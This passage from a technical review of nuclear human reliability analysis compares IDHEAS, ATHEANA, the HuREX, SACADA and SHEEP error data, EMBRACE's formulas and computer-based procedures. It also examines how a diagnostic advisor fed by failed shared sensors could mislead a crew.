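|---|---|
| Temporarily incomplete or not readily available | 0.005 |
| A small portion of key information missing | 0.05 |
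| Key information masked, or a key indication missing | 0.2 |
| Source may be temporarily unreliable, and personnel know it | 0.01 |
| Source may be unreliable and personnel probably recognize this, or key information conflicts | 0.05 |
| Key information highly uncertain | 0.1 |
| Key information misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |

The relief-valve lamp belongs in the last row, for misleading information, which has a value of 0.3. If the lamp had been broken and the crew had known it, the value would have been 0.2, the entry for a missing indication. This difference seems small, because a crew with no indication has a reason to look elsewhere and a crew with a false one does not. But the 0.3 covers every kind of misleading information, from a reading that three others contradict to one that the rest of the panel supports.

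The lamp also fits the attribute for instruments whose failure modes are not transparent, which would double the value from 0.3 to 0.6. Applying both would count the same misunderstanding twice, so the analyst should normally keep 0.3. Conflicting evidence raises a similar problem because it has a value of 0.05 in the information table and 0.1 in the task complexity table. The analyst has to decide which one describes the difficulty.

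IDHEAS and ATHEANA can be used together. Analysts can use ATHEANA to find an error-forcing context and weight it by its frequency, then describe that context in IDHEAS to get an error probability. An analyst who uses IDHEAS alone might never think to include failed detectors, even though the method could correctly estimate their effect.

### The reliance on expert judgment

ATHEANA uses expert judgment instead of a table like the one above. Under its user's guide, the analyst brings experts together, preferably in one room, and explains the context to them. They discuss the evidence, each gives a probability with an uncertainty range, and the group builds a consensus estimate. This lets them consider how several difficulties interact, which fixed weights cannot do well. However, another group could reach a different number without either group making an obvious mistake.

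The developers knew about this weakness. *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*, by Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, describes a 1998 peer review of a draft of the method and an initial test of it. The foreword to the revised NRC report of 2000 still listed quantification among the areas where efficiency and repeatability needed work. According to the report's summary, ATHEANA would make analyses more consistent. That may be true of the search, which follows written steps, but the report gives less reason to expect consistency in the final probabilities.

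Another reason for caution is that plant trainers were sometimes surprised by how their own crews responded in the simulator, both in the overcooling study and in an earlier trial application of the method. Trainers are among the people an analyst would most want on an expert panel. The NRC staff therefore recommend simulator exercises for the specific scenario wherever possible, but warn that crews may behave differently in a real accident.

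Simulators also let analysts compare predicted and observed performance. The NRC staff cite two such benchmarks: an international study published in 2014, which used data from the HAMMLAB research simulator in Norway, and a 2016 study with crews on a US plant's simulator. Such benchmarks can check the probability of an unsafe act in a given context, the second term in ATHEANA's formula. They cannot check the first term, the probability of the context itself, because the experimenters choose the context. They also cannot easily show whether an analyst would have thought of that context without being told. An analyst could therefore use a method that did well in a benchmark and still miss the situation that dominates a plant's risk.

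The strongest evidence of ATHEANA's usefulness is its application in the overcooling study, which contributed to the NRC's finding that it could relax its rule on the subject without adding significant risk. But according to the user's guide, ATHEANA has been applied too few times to settle when the extra effort is worthwhile.

### A confident wrong diagnosis as a misleading indication

Much of the error-forcing context that AI advisory systems introduce is familiar, although an undated wiki article, *ATHEANA*, describes it as a new category. Suppose the advisor in the tube rupture wrongly ranks a coolant leak first, with a score of 0.85. Like the lamp at Three Mile Island, the advisor shows no sign of a fault, and its wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one with that score.

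The wrong diagnosis may also fit what the crew expects, especially since, according to the user's guide, people tend to explain new events by ones they have met often or recently, give extra weight to the first evidence they see, and pay most attention to whatever is most prominent. An advisor that puts a familiar accident at the top of a screen in the first minutes could trigger all of these tendencies.

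The advisor may be less dangerous than the lamp in one respect, because its ranked list may still show the tube rupture in second place, while the lamp gave only one answer. This helps only if the crew looks at the second entry and has time to test it.

The advisor's dependence on shared sensors is a more serious difference in practice, although it is not new in principle. ATHEANA already includes questions about indications calculated from failed instruments, and its example is a safety margin calculated from reactor pressure. An engineer can trace that calculation and predict its error. With a trained model, the engineer can list the inputs but usually has to run the model to learn how a failed detector affects the ranking.

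The context-weighted sum shows how much the shared sensors matter. The figures in the following example are invented. The detectors fail in 2 percent of ruptures, and when they work, the advisor is wrong in 3 percent of ruptures. When the detectors fail, the advisor is wrong in 60 percent of ruptures in the "shared failure" columns. In the "independent" columns, the analyst assumes that the advisor's error rate is still 3 percent when the detectors fail.

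| Detectors | Advice | Crew error probability | Context probability, shared failure | Contribution | Context probability, independent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | Right | 0.002 | 0.9506 | 0.0019 | 0.9506 | 0.0019 |
| Working | Wrong | 0.05 | 0.0294 | 0.0015 | 0.0294 | 0.0015 |
| Failed | Right | 0.1 | 0.0080 | 0.0008 | 0.0194 | 0.0019 |
| Failed | Wrong | 0.7 | 0.0120 | 0.0084 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
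| Total | | | | 0.0126 | | 0.0057 |

Suppose the crew's error probability without the advisor is 0.013, as in the earlier sum. An analyst who assumed independence would conclude that the advisor cuts this probability by more than half. When the analysis includes the shared failure, the advisor makes almost no difference, even though it is right in 96 percent of ruptures. Two thirds of the remaining risk comes from the 1.2 percent of ruptures in which the detectors and the advisor are both wrong.

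The advisor's failures are also harder to list in advance than a detector's. A detector can stick, drift, fail high or fail low, and equipment records help the analyst estimate how often. The user's guide uses these records to quantify most contexts. A new model has no such failure history, and unfamiliar readings can cause it to err even when every sensor works. An expert panel is a poor substitute for these records because ATHEANA requires its experts to have relevant experience.

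The guide words could still be useful if analysts applied them to the advisor as well as the plant. Analysts could simulate the smaller leak, the late sample and the dead detector, singly and in combination, and record which cases produce a wrong diagnosis with a high score. A computer can run thousands of these cases without a crew, so analysts could reserve simulator sessions with crews for the most troublesome ones. They would have to weight each case by how often it would occur in the plant, because a search designed to find wrong diagnoses will produce them more often than a crew would encounter them. They would also need to repeat the search whenever engineers retrained the model, since a correction for one accident can change the advice for another.

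## Measured error probabilities in analog and digital control rooms

Expert panels estimating how often crews make mistakes in a digital control room can now start from counted errors. KAERI uses a system called HuREX (Human Reliability data Extraction) to collect these errors from the routine simulator training of licensed Korean crews. The simulators are full-scope, meaning they replicate the whole control room of the crew's own plant. KAERI has applied the same counting rules to analog and digital rooms, so the two sets of results can be compared.

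### What counts as an error in HuREX

Errors are counted per primitive task, the smallest piece of work that a procedure instruction calls for. An instruction to check that an isolation valve has closed contains two primitive tasks: the supervisor asks a board operator to check, and the board operator reads the indicator and reports back. A recording of one accident yields hundreds of these tasks, so a fairly small number of training sessions can produce usable error rates.

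Analysts review the video, plant readings, and logs of screens and controls, and record whether the crew succeeded at each task and under what conditions. *SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the result for the APR1400 as a table of 45,000 rows and 60 columns. The table draws on the 165 training records from 2017 to 2019 that include the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors.

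An error in HuREX has to leave the plant less safe. Kim, Park and Presley, in *Findings from APR1400 Human Reliability Data Analysis*, explain that analysts count a departure from the procedure only if it leads to one of three things:

- the wrong operation of equipment
- a wrong move within or between procedures
- a wrong communication with people outside the control room

Under this rule, opening the wrong screen does not count as an error if the operator notices and goes to the right one. This suits a risk model, where only failures with consequences matter, but it gives lower error rates than counting every slip would.

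### Error rates by task in the APR1400

The table gives the digital counts that Park and colleagues published, with errors of omission and commission added together.

| Task | Errors | Opportunities | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the state of an indicator | 19 | 9,572 | 0.0020 |
| Compare a reading with a set value | 1 | 6,930 | 0.0001 |
| Evaluate a trend | 4 | 2,121 | 0.0019 |
| Verify an alarm | 1 | 1,387 | 0.0007 |
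| Combine several pieces of information | 2 | 598 | 0.0033 |
| Other information gathering | 0 | 2,184 | 0 |
| Identify the overall plant status | 1 | 197 | 0.0051 |
| Diagnose | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Predict | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Operate a two-position control | 37 | 2,762 | 0.013 |
| Set a continuous control | 4 | 87 | 0.046 |
| Regulate something as it changes | 29 | 556 | 0.052 |
| Notify people outside the control room | 7 | 366 | 0.019 |

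The first six rows cover detection and monitoring tasks. Crews made 27 errors in 22,792 of these tasks, about one in 840, and all were errors of commission. Many occurred early in an emergency, when operators had to work out what was happening while doing several other things. The error rate for execution tasks (the last four rows) was about 17 times as high.

None of the execution errors came from screen navigation, though earlier research had warned of such errors. Kim, Park and Presley offer three reasons. First, the definition of an error excludes a wrong screen that the operator soon corrects. Second, these operators had trained on the system, whereas many earlier experiments used students. Third, the APR1400 displays let an operator reach any screen from the main one in one or two steps. The data cannot separate these explanations, so an analyst should not assume that navigation is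 harmless in a plant with deeper menus.

The diagnosis row matters most for an advisor, but it rests on very little data. Crews mostly reached a diagnosis by following procedure steps, which HuREX counts as other kinds of task, so 165 records contain only 12 tasks coded as diagnosing. Crews made no errors in those 12 tasks, which is weak evidence that the error probability is low. Park and colleagues' statistical estimate of that probability has a mean of 0.039 and a 95th percentile of 0.145.

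### Comparing the two kinds of control room

The table of counts in Park and colleagues' letter, RIL 2024-05, combines data from analog and digital control rooms. Its six response-planning rows, which cover moving through procedures and giving instructions, come from analog rooms and are labeled that way. Park and colleagues chose analog data for these rows because they were comparing HuREX with an experiment that used paper procedures. The column total of 31,962 tasks and 189 errors includes both the analog and digital rows, so it does not describe either kind of room on its own.

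Park and Kim's *Can we directly apply existing human reliability data* reports totals of 129 errors in 10,768 tasks for analog crews and 251 errors in 44,568 tasks for digital crews. The error counts by activity in the NRC letter add up to the same digital total and to one fewer analog error, so both publications probably describe the same records. If so, subtracting the letter's digital figures from Park and Kim's totals gives the response-planning figures that the letter's table leaves out.

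| Tasks | Analog errors / tasks | Analog rate | Digital errors / tasks | Digital rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response planning | 84 / 5,186 | 0.016 | 146 / 17,792 | 0.008 |
| All other tasks | 45 / 5,582 | 0.008 | 105 / 26,776 | 0.004 |
| Total | 129 / 10,768 | 0.012 | 251 / 44,568 | 0.006 |

The digital error rate is about half the analog rate for both planning and other work, so a different mix of the two does not by itself explain the overall improvement.

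The changes for individual tasks are less reliable. Park and Kim report that the estimated error probability fell by between 63 and 99 percent for seven of the eight information-gathering tasks. For the eighth, verifying an indicator, it rose by 300 percent, to four times the analog value.

That increase is uncertain because it rests on very few analog errors. The analog rate is a quarter of the digital rate, or about 0.0005, and the analog campaign recorded at most 5,582 tasks outside response planning, so the estimate reflects at most about three errors. A few more would have removed most of the difference. The increase would be worrying if confirmed, because reading indicators is the most common task in the table. Some of the reductions are also uncertain. For example, digital crews made no errors in reading a simple value, and a raw rate of zero would give a reduction of 100 percent.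 The reported 82 percent must therefore come from a statistical estimate that depends partly on how many readings the analysts observed.

Park and Kim conclude that digital control rooms need their own data. The comparison supports this, but it cannot show that the screens caused the improvement, because the analog simulators replicate plants built in the 1980s and the reactor and its procedures changed along with the interface. A better test would put similar crews through the same accidents with each interface. The international benchmark at the Halden simulator in Norway was designed to test HRA methods rather than compare interfaces.

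### From primitive tasks to an event in EMBRACE

EMBRACE turns the HuREX data into the probability of a human failure event by adding a time part and a cognitive part.

The time part compares the time available, Ta, with the time required, Tr:

P(time) = 1 − Φ[ln(Ta / Tr) / σ]

Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and σ describes how much crews vary in speed. Kim and colleagues set σ at 0.3403, based on response times in the APR1400 simulators. For the tube rupture, with 20 minutes required and 30 available, the formula gives a probability of 0.12, compared with 0.085 with the NRC's default σ. The probability falls to 0.01 when the time available is about 2.2 times the time required.

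For the cognitive part, the analyst identifies the primitive tasks that the crew must get right and looks up a base probability for each. Kim and colleagues refer to 22 task types but list values for 21. The list in the NRC letter has the same 21 plus manipulations that no procedure calls for, which is probably the missing type.

The analyst then weights the base probabilities to account for poor conditions. The weights depend on whether the crew is moving through the procedures or operating equipment in that step.

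| Condition | Moving through procedures | Operating equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Complex task | 3 | 3 |
| High stress (medium stress) | 5 (2.5) | 5 (2.5) |
| Complex human–machine interface | 3 | 5 |
| Poor procedure | 5 | 5 |
| Poor communication | 2 | 2 |
| Poor training | 5 | 3 |
| Inattentiveness | 10 | 10 |

Crew dynamics has a weight of 1, so it has no effect, and a further weight covers the support functions of the computer-based procedure.

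The example below is the loss of all feedwater, chosen because Kim and colleagues (2021) broke it into primitive tasks. The crew has to recognize from falling steam generator levels that it needs the feedwater procedure, move from there to the feed-and-bleed procedure, have someone outside the control room supply power to the safety valves, and open the valves. The four critical procedure steps contain 20 primitive tasks. The calculation applies the 2026 base values to these tasks and treats the local power switch as if it were in the main control room.

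| Primitive task | Number | Base probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to another step or procedure | 3 | 0.00562 | 0.0169 |
| Operate a two-position control | 2 | 0.00184 | 0.0037 |
| Direct a manipulation | 1 | 0.00196 | 0.0020 |
| Notify staff outside the control room | 1 | 0.00184 | 0.0018 |
| Enter a step, or direct a notification | 5 | 0.000185 | 0.0009 |
| Verify an alarm or compare a reading | 4 | 0.00011 | 0.0004 |
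| Direct information gathering | 4 | 0.0000622 | 0.0002 |
| Total | 20 | | 0.026 |

Medium stress multiplies the total by 2.5, giving 0.065. A later procedure step requires the crew to check that feed-and-bleed is working. The 2021 analysis used a failure probability of 0.5 for this recovery, which reduces the cognitive part to 0.032. With its older base values and a different set of context factors, the 2021 analysis got 0.078 before this recovery and 0.039 after it.

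The crew has about 20 minutes. If it needs 10 minutes (an assumed figure), the time part is 0.021 and the event probability is 0.053. If it needs 12 minutes, the time part rises to 0.067 and the event probability to 0.099. A two-minute uncertainty in the time needed therefore affects the event probability more in this case than the choice between normal and medium stress.

Nearly two-thirds of the cognitive part of the error probability comes from three transfers between steps or procedures. Opening the valves contributes much less. An analyst trying to reduce this risk would first examine the instructions for these transfers.

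EMBRACE also has a formula for a second failure, B, that follows a first one, A:

P(B given A) = [TRI + (PTS + CRD) × RF] × CS + P(B) × ACE

TRI is the chance that A used up the time needed for B. PTS measures how similar the paths through the procedures are, and CRD is 0.5 if both actions depend on the same cue and zero otherwise. RF reduces these two terms when the crew has time to reconsider. CS removes the whole bracket if a different crew takes over, and ACE raises B's own probability if A made the situation more stressful or complicated. In the tube rupture, an analyst could reasonably set CRD to 0.5 if the same ranking from the advisor prompted both the isolation and the cooldown.

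The method is less useful for estimating the probability of a wrong diagnosis, because none of its weights covers missing or misleading information. The base probability for diagnosing is 0.00216, and even the largest weight, inattentiveness, raises it only to 0.022. By comparison, IDHEAS gave 0.45 for failing to understand the situation in the tube rupture with failed detectors. HuREX records whether a scenario includes a failed indicator, but the 2021 regression found no significant factors for interpreting the situation, and it was unlikely to find any with only one error in 213 such tasks.

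### Three values for the same task

There are several estimates of the probability of a simple control error, all based on APR1400 crews. The middle column of this table combines estimates from the two 2021 papers that Kim wrote with different colleagues.

| Task | Raw digital rate | 2021 base estimate | 2026 EMBRACE base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the state of an indicator | 0.0020 | 0.00043 | 0.00011 |
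| Operate a two-position control | 0.013 | 0.0054 | 0.0018 |
| Regulate something as it changes | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| Transfer to another step | – | 0.022 | 0.0056 |
| Enter the next step | – | 0.00078 | 0.00019 |

Context probably explains most of the gap between the first two columns. A raw rate averages over everything that happened in training, and instructors design training accidents to be difficult. A base estimate is meant to remove the effect of those difficulties and describe the task in ordinary conditions. In the 2021 regression, for example, an urgent additional task multiplied the error probability of information-gathering tasks by about 4.5. Multiplying the base estimate of 0.00043 by 4.5 gives 0.0019, almost exactly the raw rate for indicators.

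EMBRACE also pools six information-gathering tasks under one base probability, although reading indicators accounts for 19 of the 21 errors in that group. The pooled value understates the error probability for reading an indicator because it includes thousands of comparisons with almost no errors.

The further drop in base error probabilities between 2021 and 2026, by a factor of two to four, is harder to explain. The 2026 paper describes its base values as idealized probabilities for nominal conditions, and it uses a different set of context factors from the 2021 regression. If the newer analysis attributes more of the observed errors to poor conditions, its base probabilities would be lower. This would be legitimate, but the base values should then be used only with the weights from the same analysis.

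Mixing the sets can cause large errors. An analyst who applied EMBRACE's weight for high stress to the raw rate for a two-position control would get 0.067 instead of 0.009, and would count the stress in the training sessions twice.

### A second database and the same event

Plant instructors and operators enter the results in the NRC's database, SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization, and Debriefing Application), themselves. They choose the tasks that matter in an exercise and judge whether the crew met expectations. A single entry may cover several procedure steps. For the feedwater accident, Kim and colleagues used about 18,000 entries from an analog Westinghouse plant.

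Three teams of analysts calculated the probability of the feed-and-bleed failure from these data and got 0.019, 0.039 and 0.061. The HuREX figure for the digital plant was also 0.039, which is within a factor of about two of all three. Kim and colleagues say that the HuREX and SACADA results differ by up to a factor of 3.2, but 3.2 is the ratio of the highest to the lowest of the three SACADA estimates.

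The choice of comparable cases explains much of the spread in estimates. For the decision to start feed-and-bleed, one team used only entries with exactly matching recorded contexts and estimated an error probability of 0.053. Another team also accepted similar contexts, found 4 failures in 1,169 entries, and estimated 0.0034. Exact matching leaves few cases, but relaxing it adds easier ones. The choice of matching rule can change the result by more than the analog–digital difference in HuREX.

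The agreement at 0.039 is also less meaningful than it looks. Only the digital plant needed a local operator to supply power to the valves, the crews recognized the need for feed-and-bleed from different cues, and the analysts assumed different amounts of time. Kim and colleagues sensibly decline to rank the two plants.

### Students, operators and simpler simulators

Experiments with students are much cheaper than sessions with licensed crews, and the first experiments on soft controls used students. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2012), in *Basic Human Error Probabilities in Advanced MCRs when Using Soft Control*, had 21 nuclear engineering students handle a tube rupture on the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a computer model of a Westinghouse plant.

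The students selected the wrong object with a probability of 0.009 and omitted an operation with a probability of 0.004. The matching THERP values are 0.003 or 0.005 for selection and 0.01 for omission. After accounting for the uncertainty in the THERP values, Jang and colleagues conclude that soft controls reduce omissions and have no significant effect on selection. This conclusion is based on only 5 omissions and 11 wrong selections, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the controls because it sets students on a simulator against handbook values for plant personnel.

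Researchers in the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) at Idaho National Laboratory separated the effects of the operator and the simulator more carefully. They tested 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 students, each working alone, using the Compact Nuclear Simulator and Rancor, a simpler program in which one person runs a small simulated plant. The table compares three of the resulting error rates, reported by Park and colleagues, with those of crews in the full-scope digital control room.

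| Task | Rancor, students | Rancor, operators | Compact simulator, students | Compact simulator, operators | Full-scope, crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify an indicator | 0.0044 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.0056 | 0.0020 |
| Operate a two-position control | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | 0.0093 | 0.0077 | 0.013 |
| Regulate something as it changes | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.008 | 0.052 |

Overall, students made about 1.5 times as many errors as licensed operators on Rancor and about 3 times as many on the compact simulator. But the choice of simulator could matter far more than expertise. Licensed operators failed to regulate a changing quantity in 35 percent of attempts on Rancor and in less than 1 percent on the compact simulator, where the task has the same name but plainly involves different work.

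The SHEEP researchers hope to infer full-scope error rates from those measured in simplified simulators. These results suggest that no single conversion factor will work, because the operators' error rate is lower in the full-scope room than in the compact simulator for indicators but higher for both kinds of control. Part of this difference must come from the change from one person to a crew and from the accidents chosen.

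SHEEP also provides little data on diagnosis. One of the Rancor scenarios is a tube rupture with a failed indicator, very close to the running example, but researchers cannot record diagnosis as a separate task in Rancor. On the compact simulator, they recorded 37 diagnoses and one error, which a student made.

### Did automation cause more errors?

In their study of automation, Park and colleagues compared automatic and manual tasks in three versions of a Rancor reactor startup. In one version everything ran automatically, and in the others the participant controlled either the rods or the feedwater by hand. They recorded whether each task was automated or manual and whether the participant made an error, then fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

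| Group | Regression coefficient | Significant at the 90 percent level |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.651 | Yes |
| Students | 4.119 | Yes |
| Licensed operators | 1.683 | No |

Park and colleagues read these coefficients as multipliers, which would mean that automation made students' error probability 4.119 times as high. But a logistic coefficient is a change in the logarithm of the odds, where the odds are the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. Raising e to the power of the coefficient gives the ratio of the odds. If the published figures are coefficients, automation made the odds of an error 14 times as high overall and 62 times as high for students.

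The figures are more likely to be odds ratios already, but mislabeled. The correlation between automation and error was only 0.066 overall and 0.094 for students, which fits a modest effect better than a 62-fold one. Even so, an odds ratio approximates a ratio of probabilities only when errors are rare. If students failed a manual task 20 percent of the time, an odds ratio of 4.119 would raise that to 51 percent, about two and a half times as high. Rancor's most error-prone tasks have error rates in this range, so none of the three figures is safe to use as a weight in IDHEAS.

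The mechanism Park and colleagues describe is more useful than the error probabilities they measured. While the automatic control raised the reactor's power, participants were supposed to watch the core temperature and open bypass valves to keep it below 399°C. Many students stopped watching, and the reactor shut itself down if the temperature exceeded the limit. An operator who relies on an advisor could similarly neglect the steam generator levels.

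Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect operators from this problem, since the effect was not significant among licensed operators. The evidence for this is weak, because the sample may have been too small to show an effect, and they report no test of whether operators and students differed. The errors they describe are also evidence against this. In the fully automatic startup, 6 of the 15 licensed operators caused a reactor trip, compared with 3 of the 15 students, although two more students failed to check the temperature.

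### Slower work on digital screens

Errors are harder to measure than time because few actions go wrong. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, compared 253 timed actions on analog-style panels with 179 on a digital interface. In both cases, reactor operators were starting up a turbine. The GOMS-HRA method breaks work into elementary actions, such as checking a reading or operating a control, and assigns each a time and an error probability.

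The digital group was slower overall, with significant differences for four of the six kinds of action tested: operating a control, looking for information, obtaining it, and giving or receiving instructions. The differences for making decisions and setting values were not significant. Steps that explicitly called for finding a screen took 30 seconds on average, which would account for the whole gap if every digital action had included such a step. Ulrich and Boring therefore added navigation to their list of elementary actions.

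The main difficulty is that the analog group had trained on its panels for years and the digital group had only a short introduction. Unfamiliarity would slow some kinds of action more than others, because an operator who doesn't know the screens takes longer to find a control but no longer to make a decision. Ulrich and Boring acknowledge the difference in training, but they are wrong to conclude from the uneven slowdown that unfamiliarity cannot be the whole explanation.

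Slower work is not necessarily less reliable. In an HRA calculation, the extra time belongs in the time component, and it may make no difference if the crew has an hour to spare.

### Omissions, commissions and the limits of the counts

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2017) came to a less favorable view of digital work than KAERI. *Human Reliability Analysis for Digitized Nuclear Power Plants* reports on their five-year project at LingAo II, the first plant in China to combine a digital control room with procedures based on the plant's physical state. The project included about 600 hours of observing and recording 20 crews in the simulator. They found that managing the interface added to operators' mental load and that errors of commission had increased significantly. Of their 39 types of error, 18 concern interface management.

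Zou and colleagues classified 59 percent of errors as commissions and 21 percent as omissions. In the digital HuREX data, omissions outnumbered commissions by 158 to 93. The data sources differ too much to attribute this reversal to the two plants. Zou and colleagues relied heavily on more than 400 short reports in which operators described their own small mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or opening the wrong screen. Operators can report a wrong click more easily than a missed step they never noticed. HuREX analysts check every instruction against the recording, which exposes omissions, and they ignore a wrong screen that has no effect on the plant.

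The reports also don't count how many times operators acted correctly, so the percentages describe the mix of reported errors but not how often any of them happens. The project did use its own new method to estimate probabilities for 37 events, and these were lower than the SPAR-H estimates. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that the new method avoids SPAR-H's excessive conservatism. But they report no comparison with observed failure rates, so the new method could equally be underestimating the probabilities.

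The best-supported difference is therefore the one within HuREX, where analysts applied the same definition of error to licensed crews in analog and digital control rooms. Digital crews made about half as many errors per task, although the plant and its procedures may partly explain this. The large difference in error rates between gathering information and operating equipment is also well supported, because it appears within a single digital control room. The absence of navigation errors and the balance of omissions and commissions are less well supported, because they depend heavily on what the researchers chose to count. The high error rates in the student experiments reflect the participants and, even more, the simulators.

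Neither HuREX nor SHEEP provides the most important number for an advisor, the probability that a crew makes a wrong diagnosis. Neither has enough diagnoses to measure it, and neither gave its participants a wrong recommendation. An analyst can use the digital error rates for the steps around the diagnosis, such as reading the generator level or closing the valves, but has to find the misdiagnosis probability elsewhere.

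## Computer-based procedures

Crews in a digital control room make most diagnoses by following procedure steps, so the software that presents those steps influences which accident they think is happening. Each function the software takes over removes one task from the operator and creates a new one.

### Three levels of procedure automation

The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes technical standards, divides computer-based procedures into three types.

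| Type | What the software does | Task that disappears | Task that appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Displays the procedure text, often with links and placekeeping | Finding the paper procedure and marking one's place | Moving between pages on a screen, with paper as a backup |
| 2 | Also shows live plant data and evaluates step logic | Finding a reading and comparing it with the step's condition | Checking that the evaluation is right |
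| 3 | Also contains soft controls and can run sequences of steps | Opening a separate control and entering each command | Supervising the sequence and taking over if it stops |

In the tube rupture with failed radiation detectors, a supervisor using a Type 1 procedure reads a step about secondary radiation and asks a board operator for the reading. With a Type 2 procedure, the screen already shows that radiation is normal, which is wrong even though the software has worked as designed. A board operator looking at the detectors might notice that the readings have not moved at all, but the Type 2 procedure does not require anyone to look.

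The new task with Type 3 is harder than it seems. *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* (Fernandes, Bisio and Bye, 2024) describes interviews and tests with 19 participants from five Nordic control rooms. In these control rooms, software starts up and shuts down the turbine in 50 to 70 small steps. The operators reported surprises when they switched from manual to automatic operation. They also had trouble working out what remained to be done after an interruption.

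Hall, Boring and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory (2023) compared the three types in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures*. They randomly assigned 27 people to Type 1 (10 people), Type 2 (8) or Type 3 (9). Most were interns at the laboratory, and 19 had no experience of nuclear operations. After a training video and a few minutes of practice, each person performed three reactor startups and handled three losses of feedwater on the simplified Rancor simulator.

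| Average result | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental workload, self-rated | 5.78 | 5.08 | 4.67 |
| Situation awareness, self-rated | 5.57 | 6.14 | 5.23 |
| Actions during loss of feedwater | 54 | 39 | 34 |
| Startup time (seconds) | 545 | 543 | 516 |
| Loss-of-feedwater time (seconds) | 540 | 535 | 493 |

Workload was significantly higher with Type 1 than with Type 2 or Type 3, and participants using Type 1 more often failed to finish. The differences in time were not significant. Type 2 gave better situation awareness than Type 3 during startup, though not overall, and had the fewest reactor trips. Hall and colleagues suggest that Type 2 may be the best compromise.

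The evidence for that is weak. The analysis treats each trial as independent, so ten people's startups count as 30 separate results, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The count of trips also includes those from the loss of feedwater scenario, in which participants had to shut the reactor down. The experiment did not test the new tasks under the conditions that make them difficult, such as a wrong step evaluation or an interrupted sequence.

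### Slower diagnosis in the APR1400

Licensed crews also take longer with computer-based procedures, according to the APR1400 training records. Kim and colleagues measured the time from the reactor trip to the end of the diagnostic procedure and compared it with an older database from analog control rooms. The table adds standard deviations, calculated from the published figures, and 95th percentiles, which assume lognormally distributed times.

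| Time to diagnosis | Analog rooms | APR1400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (minutes) | 5.8 | 8.2 |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.530 | 0.354 |
| Standard deviation (minutes) | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 95th percentile (minutes) | 11.6 | 13.3 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Kim and colleagues attribute both the longer time and the smaller variation to the requirement that operators click every instruction after carrying it out. This keeps operators from skipping steps and, in their account, makes crews work at a more similar pace.

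The second part of the explanation may be unnecessary. If clicking had added the same 2.4 minutes to every crew's time, the standard deviation would have stayed at 3.1 minutes and the coefficient of variation would have fallen to 0.38 anyway. Most of the apparent gain in consistency therefore comes from dividing by a larger mean. The comparison is also between different plants and procedures, so it cannot show how much of the delay comes from clicking.

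Even so, both the shorter time and the wider spread affect the estimated chance of running out of time. With 20 minutes required and 30 available, the EMBRACE time formula gave 0.12 for the tube rupture. If crews needed 2.4 minutes less, the result would be 0.06 with the same spread, but 0.14 with the spread of the analog crews in diagnosis. An analyst who takes the shorter time from analog data should therefore take the wider spread too.

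Clicking a step in a computer-based procedure doesn't show that the operator did the check. In their LingAo II project, Zhang and Zou found that operators habitually ignored some procedures, and traced most omissions to procedures that took too long or had a complicated form. Requiring operators to click each step would prevent some of these omissions but would also make long procedures longer. A crew short of time could then click through steps without doing the checks.

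### How EMBRACE credits procedure support

In EMBRACE, the factor "support function of computer-based procedure" has a weight of 2 for steps that move through the procedures and 3 for steps that operate equipment. If these weights applied when support is good, as the name suggests, support would increase the error probability.

The weights make sense only if they apply when the support is poor or missing. In their EMBRACE paper, Kim and colleagues explain that the weights magnify the base probabilities as conditions get worse. The base probabilities already include the benefit of the support because they come from APR1400 crews, who normally had a working procedure system. An analyst who divided them by 2 or 3 to credit the support would count that benefit twice.

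The paper does not define how poor the support must be before the weight applies. In the clearest case, total loss of support, the weight would raise the probability of a wrong transfer between procedures from 0.0056 to 0.011, and of an error with a two-position control from 0.0018 to 0.0055. For feed-and-bleed cooling, the sum of the base probabilities would rise from 0.026 to between 0.052 and 0.078, depending on how the analyst classified the steps. It is less clear whether the weight applies when a system still displays steps but no longer evaluates them, because part of the support remains.

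The higher weight for operating equipment is odd, since procedure software mainly helps crews move through steps. The factor also cannot represent support better than the APR1400's, so an advisor that helped crews choose the right procedure would not change the estimate, however well it performed.

Poor procedure quality has a weight of 5 for both kinds of step, the same as high stress, and would raise the probability of a wrong transfer to 0.028. The training records may explain the size of this weight. Kim and colleagues found that the clarity of labels and instructions, and of the structure linking them, could significantly affect how reliably crews followed procedures. They also observed that crews using computer-based procedures relied more on the exact wording. They infer that procedure quality matters more in the APR1400, although they do not report a comparable effect for analog rooms.

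If they are right, support and procedure quality are linked. A crew that has learned to act on the screen's wording may be less likely than an experienced crew with a paper procedure to recognize an ambiguous instruction and ask what its writers intended. Better support could therefore make a badly written step more dangerous, and separate weights for support and quality would not account for that.

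### When the procedure system fails

Losing the procedure system changes the crew's task enough to justify a separate event in the risk model. A 2011 paper by Boring and others, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, lists failures to consider in computerized procedures, including problems switching to backup procedures and partial loss of functions. Total loss is obvious to the crew, but a wrong evaluation of a step may not be, so the two need different error probabilities.

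In a simulator study published in 2018 and also described by Fernandes and colleagues, Taylor and others had operators use the procedure system of the AP1000, an American reactor design. The researchers made the automatic step evaluation fail, then the automatic placekeeping, and then the whole system, which forced the operators to switch to paper procedures.

The operators always double-checked the steps, whatever the system indicated, but they sometimes missed its wrong indications. These errors were especially hard to notice when the system showed what the operators expected to see. When placekeeping or the whole system failed, some operators struggled to remember which step they had reached. The summary gives no error rates, so an analyst can use the study to identify failures but not to quantify them.

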